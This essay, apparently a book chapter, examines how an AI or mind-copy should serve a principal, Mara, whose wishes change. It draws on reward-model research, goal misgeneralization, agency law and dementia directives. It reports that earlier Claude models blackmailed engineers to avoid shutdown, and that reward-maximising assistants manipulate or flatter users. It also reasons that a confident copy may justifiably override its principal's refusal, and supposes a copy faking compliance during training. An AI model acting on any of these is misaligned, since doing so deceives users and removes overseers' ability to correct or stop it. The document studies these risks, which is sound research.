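A simple form of Mara's dispute could arise with an ordinary AI assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximize her eventual satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, since that is easier than improving her habits. Alice would end up genuinely satisfied, but the prospect might have horrified her when she made her first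 request.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. They replace the single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state. This state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

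In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the idea at first, and the first showing scores −100, but it converts him, and each later showing scores 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that serves his initial wishes will leave him alone, but if he starts out as a believer and later drifts away, it will pull him back, which they call *reward lock-in*.

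Their second example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, who longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial wishes encourages him to become one. He then hates the life and scores it −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him. Serving someone's old wishes can therefore change her. Mara's copy might likewise make the gift and leave her poor and regretful, with wishes very different from the ones it served.

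Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Wishes that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Often rewards changing her wishes |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Rewards this even more, because her earlier objections don't count |
| Initial | Those she has at the start | Can lock her in, or make her miserable |
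| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the AI | Can't improve on how she would have changed anyway, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that step, provided the AI hasn't affected how they develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic | Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward influence |
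| Privileged | One set singled out as correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may change her |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | May permit nothing except inaction |

The "initial" objective corresponds to fixed-aims loyalty, and the "real-time" and "final" objectives are versions of tracking loyalty. The "privileged" objective corresponds to idealized loyalty, and Carroll and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's proposal as an example. They also argue that developers already use some of these objectives without saying so. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the final one, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

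Limiting how far ahead the AI plans helps prevent some kinds of influence. Suppose persuading Mara lowers the copy's score by 5, and each year of satisfaction adds 10 if she is persuaded and 6 if she isn't. A copy that plans one year ahead scores 5 with persuasion and 6 without it, so it leaves her alone. Over two years the totals are 15 and 12, so it persuades her. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two sets of wishes, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always change the old wishes if the new ones give a higher average score in the long run. But an AI that plans only a short way ahead also misses long-term harm. In their example, clickbait pleases a user today but erodes trust later, so a system that considers only today will always choose it.

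ParetoUD, their own proposal, permits an AI's plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing by every set of wishes the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it rules out any plan if another scores higher by some of those wishes and no lower by the rest. In the running example, Mara at thirty scores the gift 10 and keeping the estate 2, while at thirty-eight she scores them 3 and 10. If doing nothing leaves the estate as it is, the gift fails because the older Mara scores it lower than doing nothing. Long, cheap leases that score 7 at thirty and 10 at thirty-eight would pass. But if she has already signed a transfer that goes through unless the copy stops it, doing nothing scores 10 and 3, and the leases fail because the younger Mara scores them lower. The rule protects both Maras, but what it permits depends on what happens by default. Anyone who can edit Mara can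 also block the leases by adding a set of wishes by which they score lower than doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose wishes change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help such friends in ways everyone finds acceptable. They use deliberately tiny examples and assume that the AI knows all the person's possible wishes and how these change. In their model, a person also can't directly state a wish about *how* their wishes change. Mara would need this to tell the copy that she accepts persuasion by her tenants but not secret editing by her employer. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding it in future work.

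### Why an unsure copy asks, and when it stops

A copy that serves Mara's idealized interests doesn't know what she would want with full information. Like Armstrong's agent, it has a reason to ask, because the answer may improve what it does.

Suppose the gift is worth 10 if the ideal Mara would want it and −10 if she wouldn't, and keeping the estate is worth 0. The copy thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she would want it, so making the gift without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Suppose also that the living Mara agrees with the ideal one 80 percent of the time, whichever option the ideal one favors. If the copy asks the living Mara and does what she says, it has a 48 percent chance of making a good gift and an 8 percent chance of making a bad one, and otherwise it keeps the estate. Asking has an expected value of 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, so the copy asks her and accepts a refusal.

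After five years of study, the copy is 95 percent sure that the ideal Mara would want the gift. Making the gift without asking now has an expected value of 9, compared with 7.5 for asking and obeying her answer. If she objects anyway, the copy's confidence falls only to about 83 percent, so it goes ahead. When the stakes on both sides are equal, as here, the copy accepts a refusal only if its confidence before she refused was lower than the probability that her answer is right.

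A copy whose confidence is justified serves the ideal Mara better by overruling the living one, so this isn't a malfunction. The danger is that its confidence may be unjustified. Mara's copy remembers wanting the gift, so it could wake up more than 80 percent sure and never defer to her. It may also be confident because it has a faulty idea of how full information would affect her. Someone making a copy could add a rule that a refusal always stops it, but they would then give up idealized loyalty whenever it differs from what Mara says.

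A tracking copy tries to learn Mara's present wishes, which she is much better placed to know. If her statements about them are right 99 percent of the time, a copy weighing equal stakes would have to be more than 99 percent sure she was mistaken before it ignored her. Its deference is therefore harder to weaken, though the copy may still want to influence what she says.

### The coin at the end of the level

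Until one of the four events happens, a fixed-aims copy and a tracking copy both prepare the transfer. If Mara trains her copy by rewarding good work, she rewards both readings equally.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what can then go wrong. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't. A copy trained to serve Mara's present wishes could likewise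 learn to serve the wishes she had at thirty, because the two are the same throughout its training.

An agent with the wrong goal can also score quite well. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin, so the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Mara could misjudge her copy's goal in the same way if she counted how often it did what she asked. At thirty-eight she wants the roofs mended and the accounts in order, as she did at thirty, so a fixed-aims copy would satisfy most of her requests until the leases ended.

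Which goal an agent learns may depend on which is easiest for it to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, though nothing in its training had made color more important than shape. The old plan is probably the easier goal for Mara's copy to learn, because the copy wakes up already wanting it.

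More varied training helped these agents. When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent was much more likely to pursue a moved coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The maze results were less encouraging. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

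Mara could similarly stage events that separate the readings. Two scenes are enough in principle, if the idealized reading starts from her wishes at thirty:

| What testers tell the copy | Fixed-aims | Tracking | Idealized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Gives the land away | Gives the land away | Gives the land away |
| Mara likes the income and now wants to keep the land | Gives it away | Keeps it | Probably gives it away |
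| Mara still wants to give all of it away, but with full information would have kept the marsh as a reserve | Gives all of it away | Gives all of it away | Holds back the marsh |

Mara has to decide which response to reward in each training scene, so she can't use training to avoid choosing a reading. A few scenes may also teach something broader or narrower than she intends. A copy rewarded for following honest changes of mind might learn to follow every change, including one made by her employer.

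The scenes also have to convince the copy. Conitzer (2019) points out in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that designers can choose what an AI system remembers and forgets, which is usually impossible or wrong with people. A copy that testers restart for each scene doesn't know how many scenes it has been through. If they ran ninety-nine tests and one real case that looked identical, the copy couldn't tell which was real, and a fixed-aims copy that kept the land in the tests to look obedient would keep it in the real case too. But a copy that has worked for eight years will remember those years when Mara changes her mind. To imitate that, the testers would have to give the test copy eight years of false memories or run it in a simulation for that long.

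### Do trained values carry over?

More recent work on language models examines whether the values developers train into a model still guide it in unfamiliar situations. Some of Anthropic's earlier Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behavior.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which a model faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more such examples it fell to about 1 percent. Training the model to advise *users* who faced ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and this model also did better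 on a broader assessment of its conduct. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than showing good behavior alone. This would help Mara, because two readings can recommend the same act for different reasons. "She is entitled to run her own estate" and "she trusted me to hold her to her plan" both support preparing the transfer today, but they support different acts after she changes her mind. If training on reasons worked as well for a copy as it did for Claude, Mara could install a reading without staging every event in advance. But Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which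 violate widely shared norms, and there is no such norm about whether a copy should obey the earlier Mara or the present one.

Training on descriptions of good behavior has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In a related experiment, the benefit persisted through further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, describes a study in which training on documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned behavior from 45 percent to 9 percent.

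OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its final training as an assistant. Midtraining on documents about misaligned AI made OpenAI's model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the model behaved about the same whether the documents had described aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI presents these as early results and still hopes that other kinds of midtraining will do better.

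The later training may explain part of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which supported what the documents taught. Training in reasoning doesn't necessarily do that. A copy's years after its release are also a kind of later training. If it spends them negotiating with lawyers and collecting rent, that work may do little to maintain its loyalty.

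A copy's answers about its own values may be unreliable. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution, the models gave different answers when asked what *Claude* thinks and what *they* think. A copy might similarly describe a loyal copy perfectly without being one. Hao and Ho's self-concept experiments are more hopeful, since training on plain statements changed their models' choices as well as their self-descriptions.

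Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, has become more concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will miss problems, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI similarly found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better methods for inspecting a model's internal activity.

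Mara's copy runs on a computer, so her engineers could try to inspect it in the same way. They might find that it represents "what Mara wants" when it plans the transfer. But they would also need to find out, before she changes her mind, whether it will later check again what she wants or keep using what it remembers from the scan.

None of these experiments trains a model to serve one person and then changes what that person wants. Researchers could already do this by training a model to assist a simulated landowner whose wishes stay the same throughout training, then changing her wishes and seeing which ones the model follows. They could also vary the reasons given in training to test whether reasons can install one reading rather than another.

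### From language models to a copied mind

The lesson of the coin applies to any mind, human or not, whose training doesn't distinguish between two goals. Shulman's suggestion of training thousands of copies in different ways and keeping the best has the same weakness, because if the original's wishes never change during the contest, copies with fixed aims and copies that track those wishes can both win.

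The percentages are a much poorer guide, because a language model and a copied person start out differently. A language model learns from text by and about a great many people, and later training teaches it to play a particular character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on the character. Mara's copy already has her character, and training would have to change motives that took thirty years to form.

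The copy already cares about the families and understands why Mara distrusts her later self, so it may need little persuasion to accept fixed aims. Teaching it to obey an older Mara who has lost interest in the families could be harder, because that would go against what the copy wants. It might learn to say the right things in training and wait for the leases to end, especially if it thought the younger Mara would approve.

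The timescales also differ greatly. Researchers usually test a language model soon after training it, but eight years may pass before Mara changes her mind. If she kept her copy in storage until the leases ended, it would first meet the older Mara on the day it had to decide about the land, with only the staged scenes to prepare it.

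## What law and surveys show about serving people who change, lose capacity or die

We can't yet observe a copy serving its original for years, but agents, trustees and relatives already act for people who change their minds, lose the ability to decide or die. The rules they follow, and surveys of what people want from them, are evidence of what we expect from a loyal agent. This evidence can't prove what a copy ought to do, since a rule may last only because courts find it easy to apply.

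### Who can cancel an agent's authority?

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another to act for her. Mara's copy would need something like it to sign deeds in her name. Under Michigan's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), the power ends when the principal revokes it or dies. It also ends when she loses the capacity to make decisions, unless it is *durable*, meaning it survives her incapacity.

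Durable powers are fairly new. *The Durable Power of Attorney*, an article about Colorado law, explains that an agent's authority used to end when the principal lost capacity, and that Virginia passed the first statute to change this in 1954. The old rule removed the agent when the principal most needed one. In Colorado, a power is now durable unless the document provides otherwise, according to *General Provisions*.

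The table compares powers of attorney with two other ways to have someone carry out a plan.

| Arrangement | She changes her mind | She loses capacity | She dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power of attorney (Michigan) | She can revoke it | It ends | It ends |
| Durable power of attorney (Michigan) | She can revoke it | It continues | It ends |
| Will (England) | She can rewrite it | Her last valid will stands | It takes effect |
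| Trust with no power to revoke it (England) | It continues | It continues | It continues |

Only the trust gives Mara what she wants at thirty. If she put the land in trust for the families, the trustee would owe duties to them rather than to her, and she would have no right to take it back at thirty-eight. The law lets people bind their later selves, but usually by giving someone else a right. It doesn't normally let a person appoint an agent to act in her name against instructions she later gives while competent.

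Mara can revise her will as her wishes change, until she dies or loses capacity. Her death would end the copy's power of attorney, so if she wanted the copy to make the gift afterward, she would have to provide for that in her will. The copy may not learn of her death at once. Under a Utah statute, an agent's acts still bind the principal and her successors if the agent acts in good faith without actually knowing that its authority has ended. A copy with a similar clause in its instructions wouldn't have to check that she was alive before every signature.

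England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets someone who has granted a lasting power of attorney revoke it "at any time when he has capacity to do so". Once she has lost capacity, her objections no longer end the power, but her attorney must still consider them. Section 4 requires anyone deciding for her to act in her best interests, and to consider her past and present wishes, anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her decision. Fixed-aims, tracking and idealized loyalty draw on these same considerations. The section doesn't rank them, so the attorney has to weigh them in each case.

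Capacity is a poor test for the alteration by Mara's employer. The edited Mara understands what selling the land would mean, can weigh the price against other offers and can explain her choice, so she would probably count as competent and could dismiss the copy. English courts can set aside a transaction obtained through undue influence, which means abusing trust or power over the other person. In those cases the courts examine how a wish came about, as a copy would need to. But somebody has to bring the case, and the edited Mara wouldn't want to.

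### Trusts that outlive their purpose

A trust with fixed aims can become outdated as the world changes. Under a power called *cy-près* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), English courts can choose a new purpose for a charitable trust if the old one has become impossible or is no longer a useful way to spend the money. Under the Charities Act 2011, the court must consider the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose would be to the old one, and whether the charity would be effective in present conditions.

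Thomas Betton, a London merchant who died in the 1720s, left half of his estate to ransom British captives in Turkey and on the Barbary coast. A century later there were hardly any captives to ransom. After long litigation, the courts gave the money to charity schools, which Betton had also supported in his will. Schooling has little in common with ransoming captives, so the courts had to rely on what else Betton cared about. They would have had less evidence of that if his will had mentioned no other cause.

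Mara's gift to particular families would probably be a private trust, which cy-près doesn't cover. But Virginia, which follows the Uniform Trust Code, lets a court modify such a trust because of circumstances its maker didn't anticipate. The court must follow her "probable intention" as far as practicable. If unexpected taxes would force the families to sell, the court might replace a transfer of the deeds with long leases held in trust. This is a limited form of idealized loyalty, based on her wishes when she made the gift. Her later loss of interest in the families wouldn't justify changing the trust.

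### What happens when a company divides

No court has had to decide who inherits a divided person's authority. Company law offers the nearest parallel, because one company can split into two, each of which takes over some of its property and contracts. European Union law requires a public company that divides to first draw up terms that allocate its assets and liabilities. If the terms don't cover an asset and interpreting them doesn't settle who gets it, the successors share it in proportion to the net assets each received. If the terms don't cover a debt, each successor is liable for it, though a member state may limit that liability to the net assets the successor received.

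These terms are like Mara choosing, before the scan, which successor will instruct the copy. The fallback rules help less. Suppose she had promised the tenants new roofs. The debt rule suggests that they could ask either A or B to pay, so people who relied on her wouldn't lose out because she divided. But splitting the right to instruct the copy about the land 60/40 between A and B doesn't help if one wants to give the estate away and the other wants to keep it, because the copy can't do both.

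A dividing company also usually has shareholders, who approve the terms of the division and commonly receive shares in the successors. A and B have no common owner to take their dispute to, and the only person who could have approved a plan for both of them no longer exists.

### Deciding for patients

Medicine has had to deal most directly with conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a rough consensus that physicians must defer to patients who have the capacity to decide for themselves. Disputes about whose wishes to follow begin when a patient loses that capacity.

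A patient who can no longer decide for herself may have left an *advance directive*, a set of instructions for that situation. Otherwise, the person deciding for her can use *substituted judgment*, which means trying to choose what she would have chosen, or *best interests*, which means choosing what is best for her overall. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment is based on the values she held when she was last able to decide. Substituted judgment is therefore like idealized loyalty with a past starting point, while following a directive to the letter is like fixed-aims loyalty. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write a directive, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises.

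### Margo's directive

The best-known case of conflict is based on a real patient, Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. According to *The problem of value change*, she couldn't remember her caregivers' names and listened to the same songs again and again. Yet Firlik, who described her, thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she became demented, and that she now has a curable illness.

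Dworkin argues that they should follow the directive, both to respect her autonomy and for her own good. He defines autonomy as the ability to shape one's life according to one's own character and convictions. Margo has lost that ability, so her present wish to be treated isn't autonomous, and her last autonomous decision still stands. As for her good, Dworkin distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music, from *critical interests* in making something worthwhile of one's life as a whole. Margo still has critical interests, though she can no longer think about them. If she believed that years of dependence would spoil her life, living through them is bad for her even though she enjoys them.

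Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replies that this gives the directive more authority than it deserves. People who sign directives may know little about what dementia will be like, and once they have it they can't reconsider as a competent patient can. Many people also have no firm view of how their life as a whole should go. Dresser would have doctors attend to the patient's current pleasure and suffering, which are real whatever her directive says.

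The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions where Dworkin draws the line. Some people with Alzheimer's can no longer plan their lives but can still value things, meaning that they think those things are worth wanting and don't just have an urge for them. Jaworska thinks this capacity is enough to give their present views authority, and that others can do the planning for them. For example, a patient who still believes that helping others matters, but can't work out how to get to the volunteer center, needs someone to take them there. On this view, we would have to know whether Margo only enjoys her days or still cares about something in them.

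More recent papers continue the dispute. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* describes Emily Walsh's argument that dementia, like becoming a parent, changes how a person judges the life she ends up with, so she can't judge it properly in advance. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, accepts this framework for the sake of argument and concludes that we would still have reason to honor many directives. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) argues that the earlier self should usually prevail, especially when the later self can no longer form wishes about which of her desires should move her and so can't meaningfully reject her old commitments.

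Neither Dworkin nor the 2026 paper gives much support for following the wishes Mara had at thirty. Both give the earlier self authority because the later one has lost an ability. At thirty-eight, Mara can still shape her life and explain why she rejects her old commitment. By Dworkin's standard, her refusal is her latest autonomous decision, so the copy should follow it.

Some critics argue that severe dementia produces a new person, whom the earlier person's directive can't bind. Parfit's case of the young Russian rests on much the same idea but reaches the opposite result, because the promise stays in force when the earlier self disappears. The results seem to differ because Margo's directive would end the life of whoever she has become, while the young Russian disposes of land that his older self would otherwise have had. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*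 replies to the critics that people who dread a diagnosis of dementia expect to live with the condition themselves, not to stop existing.

### The Dutch ruling of 2020

A Dutch court had to decide what a doctor may do with such a directive. A geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had requested euthanasia in writing. Five bodies ruled on the case, according to *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands*. Prosecutors accused the doctor of murder, arguing that she should have done more to find out whether the patient still wanted to die (DutchNews, *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient*, 2020). A lower court acquitted her in 2019. Prosecutors then asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law, with no further consequences for the doctor, according to *Supreme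 Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020).

In April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal. It held that a doctor may grant an earlier written request after advanced dementia has left the patient unable to form and express her will, if several conditions are met:

- The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in that situation. Doctors may interpret it in the light of other evidence of what she intended, and not only by its wording.
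- The patient must face unbearable suffering without prospect of improvement. Another illness will usually be the cause, but dementia alone can be enough.
- Nothing she does or says may show that her actual condition differs from the one she had in mind.

The court also saw reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand. Medical Xpress (2020) reported fewer than 20 such cases between 2002, when euthanasia became legal, and the 2019 trial.

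Under the ruling, an old request permits the doctor to act but doesn't oblige her to, and the patient's present state can still prevent her from doing so. If Margo had asked for euthanasia and was as happy as Firlik described, she wouldn't meet the condition about suffering. Copiers could adopt a similar rule. Mara might authorize the gift at thirty but forbid the copy to make it if her situation turns out quite different from what she expected. She would have to describe the situation she had in mind fully enough for the copy to recognize a mismatch, which was also the difficulty with "the families who farm it".

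### How well do relatives predict a patient's choices?

Substituted judgment assumes that someone can work out what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who were mostly relatives or people the patients had picked. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses, asked the patients which treatments they would want, and asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Those who had been chosen by the patient or had discussed treatment with the patient did no better.

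Later evidence is similar, though it is less clear about whether discussing preferences makes surrogates more accurate. In studies of imagined cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71 percent between patients and surrogates, with results from 33 to 100 percent. In one of those studies, of 50 pairs, surrogates who had talked about the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

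Researchers have begun to test whether software can do better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best of its three models was right 70.6 percent of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether the language model GPT-4 could predict which of two cancer treatments a patient would choose, using 50 synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers. GPT-4 was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The model is old, so newer ones may do better.

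A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would be a language model trained on what the patient has written. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this can't add much. If her messages contain evidence of what she would want, her family can read them directly. If they don't, the model will fall back on what people like her tend to want and make it sound like her own view. An emulation could avoid this problem because it would draw on more than her writing.

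That advantage may not last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that predicting someone's preferences *about* her future isn't the same as predicting the future person's preferences. Nearly all the accuracy studies test the first. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers can't establish which treatment a patient wants once she is incapacitated, so they compare the surrogate's guess with what the patient said while healthy. A perfect score would show only that the surrogate knew the earlier self. A copy of Mara made at thirty would pass that test without knowing what she will want at thirty-eight.

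A copy that serves its original's present wishes can ask her what they are, which a surrogate for an unconscious patient cannot do. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns against using inferred preferences in place of a patient's own account when she can give one, partly because old records may miss a change in her values.

### How often do people change their minds?

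Fixing a copy's aims would cause little trouble if people rarely changed their wishes. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 studies of how stable patients' treatment preferences were over time. In 17 of them, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, and people who had planned their care in advance changed their preferences less.

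Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) found less stability in a newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, which covered 25 studies and 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Some studies linked changes to factors such as hopelessness, depression, a recent hospital stay or a poor understanding of the prognosis. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, and rely less on what patients wrote down earlier.

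Part of the difference between the reviews comes from how they count. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed even once, and they used the highest figure when a study gave several. Suppose a patient's underlying wish never changes, but on any given day there is a 10 percent chance that a bad night makes her give the opposite answer. The chance that her answers differ is 18 percent if researchers ask her twice and 52 percent if they ask seven times, the most in any of these studies. In the better studies in the review, each extra round of questions went with a share of unstable patients about 7 percentage points higher, which fits this pattern.

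A copy that acted on whatever Mara last said would therefore act on a good deal of noise, and it would hear more contradictions the more often it asked. This is a reason to make it wait until she reaffirms a change before acting on it.

Auriemma and colleagues also found that preferences were less stable among older adults without serious illness than among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients. Mara is healthy, so her wishes may be more changeable than the figures for sick patients suggest. But these studies covered treatments that many people have never thought hard about, and she has planned her gift for years. Commitment to a cause one has worked for may be steadier than an opinion about ventilators, but none of these studies measured that.

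### Which wish would people follow?

In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 about a case much like Margo's. Each participant imagined themselves, their best friend or a stranger. While healthy, this person states whether they would want treatment for a fatal but treatable illness if they had lost much of their mental ability. Decades later, the person has Alzheimer's, develops such an illness and asks for the opposite. The table shows how many participants would follow the later wish.

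| Whose treatment | Later wish is to be treated | Later wish is to refuse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend's | 77% | 63% |
| Their own | 59% | 54% |

Majorities sided with the later self in every case, even though most traditional accounts in bioethics would favor the earlier one. If people defer this much to someone who often can't recognize her family, they would presumably defer at least as much to a clear-headed Mara. But participants may have been influenced by the patient's welfare as well as her authority to decide. The patients who asked for treatment seemed happy and those who refused it seemed depressed, so following the later wish also preserved a happy life or avoided prolonging an unhappy one.

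The rows show that people deciding about their own future selves gave more weight to the earlier wish than people deciding for others did. Someone who makes a copy is deciding about her own future self, so Mara at thirty may make her copy more strictly loyal to her present aims than her friends would think right. Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own reasons better than other people's, which could also explain why they were more likely to think that their own later self would no longer be their "true self". Mara's stricter choice isn't necessarily wrong, because she may know something about her plan that her friends don't.

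Some people don't want their own instructions to be final. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54 percent of patients would prefer a surrogate to decide for them. The studies' results differed so much that the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 90 percent. A copier can't assume a standard answer, so she should say how far the copy may depart from her instructions.

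### Changes that seem to leave the "true self" intact

Many participants in these experiments seem to ask whether the later person is still herself. Toomey and colleagues found that people who thought so were generally more willing to follow her later wish if she wanted treatment, but the link was weak or absent if she didn't. A copy might ask the same question to decide when a change in Mara should count.

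*Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of how people judge whether someone is still the same person. In 2014, Strohminger and Nichols asked participants how much changes in various traits would affect this. Participants thought changes in moral character mattered most, more than memory loss. In 2015, Strohminger and Nichols studied families of people with three diseases. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which can alter moral behavior, were more likely to see the patient as a different person than relatives of patients with Alzheimer's, which mainly affects memory, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which affects movement. Most participants in this field come from Western, educated and fairly rich societies, so we don't know how widely the pattern holds.

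By this standard, Mara's growing indifference to the tenants would threaten her identity more than forgetting the year she turned thirty. But this may be weak support for a copy that ignores the change, because people tend to attribute their own values to other people's true selves. Toomey and colleagues cite work by Newman, Knobe and Bloom for this finding. The tendency may help explain why, as Tobia reports, the direction of a change affects judgments of identity.

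A copy that asks whether Mara is still herself would therefore be asking, in part, whether it approves of her. It has the values she held at thirty, so it would probably see the woman who keeps the estate as having lost her way. If she had instead decided to give away her house as well as the land, it might think she had become more truly herself. This test would lead the copy back to fixed-aims loyalty while letting it believe it was serving the real Mara.

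### From patients to a healthy original

Under the law, a competent person who changes her instructions can expect her agent to follow the new ones. Most survey participants also deferred to a person's later self, even after she had lost much of her competence. The law of agency treats capacity as a threshold above which the principal can cancel her agent's authority, but ordinary people's reasons also seem to include how the person feels now and whether she is still herself.

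Most of the medical evidence, however, concerns people who have lost mental capacity. Mara at thirty-eight may have lost only her enthusiasm, and may have learned a great deal. People who sympathize with a confused patient may not feel the same sympathy for a healthy landowner. Mara's decision also affects families who may have turned down other farms because they trusted her, whereas a directive usually concerns the patient's own body, so only the patient has a strong claim to decide. None of the surveys covered people in those families' position.

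The human agents in this evidence aged along with the people they served, but a stored copy would not. No patient in these studies had a second self who could give contrary orders, so the surveys did not measure what people would want after a fission.

However, doctors can only guess what Margo would have said before her illness if she had seen how happy she would be, whereas an earlier saved state of her could review her case and tell them.
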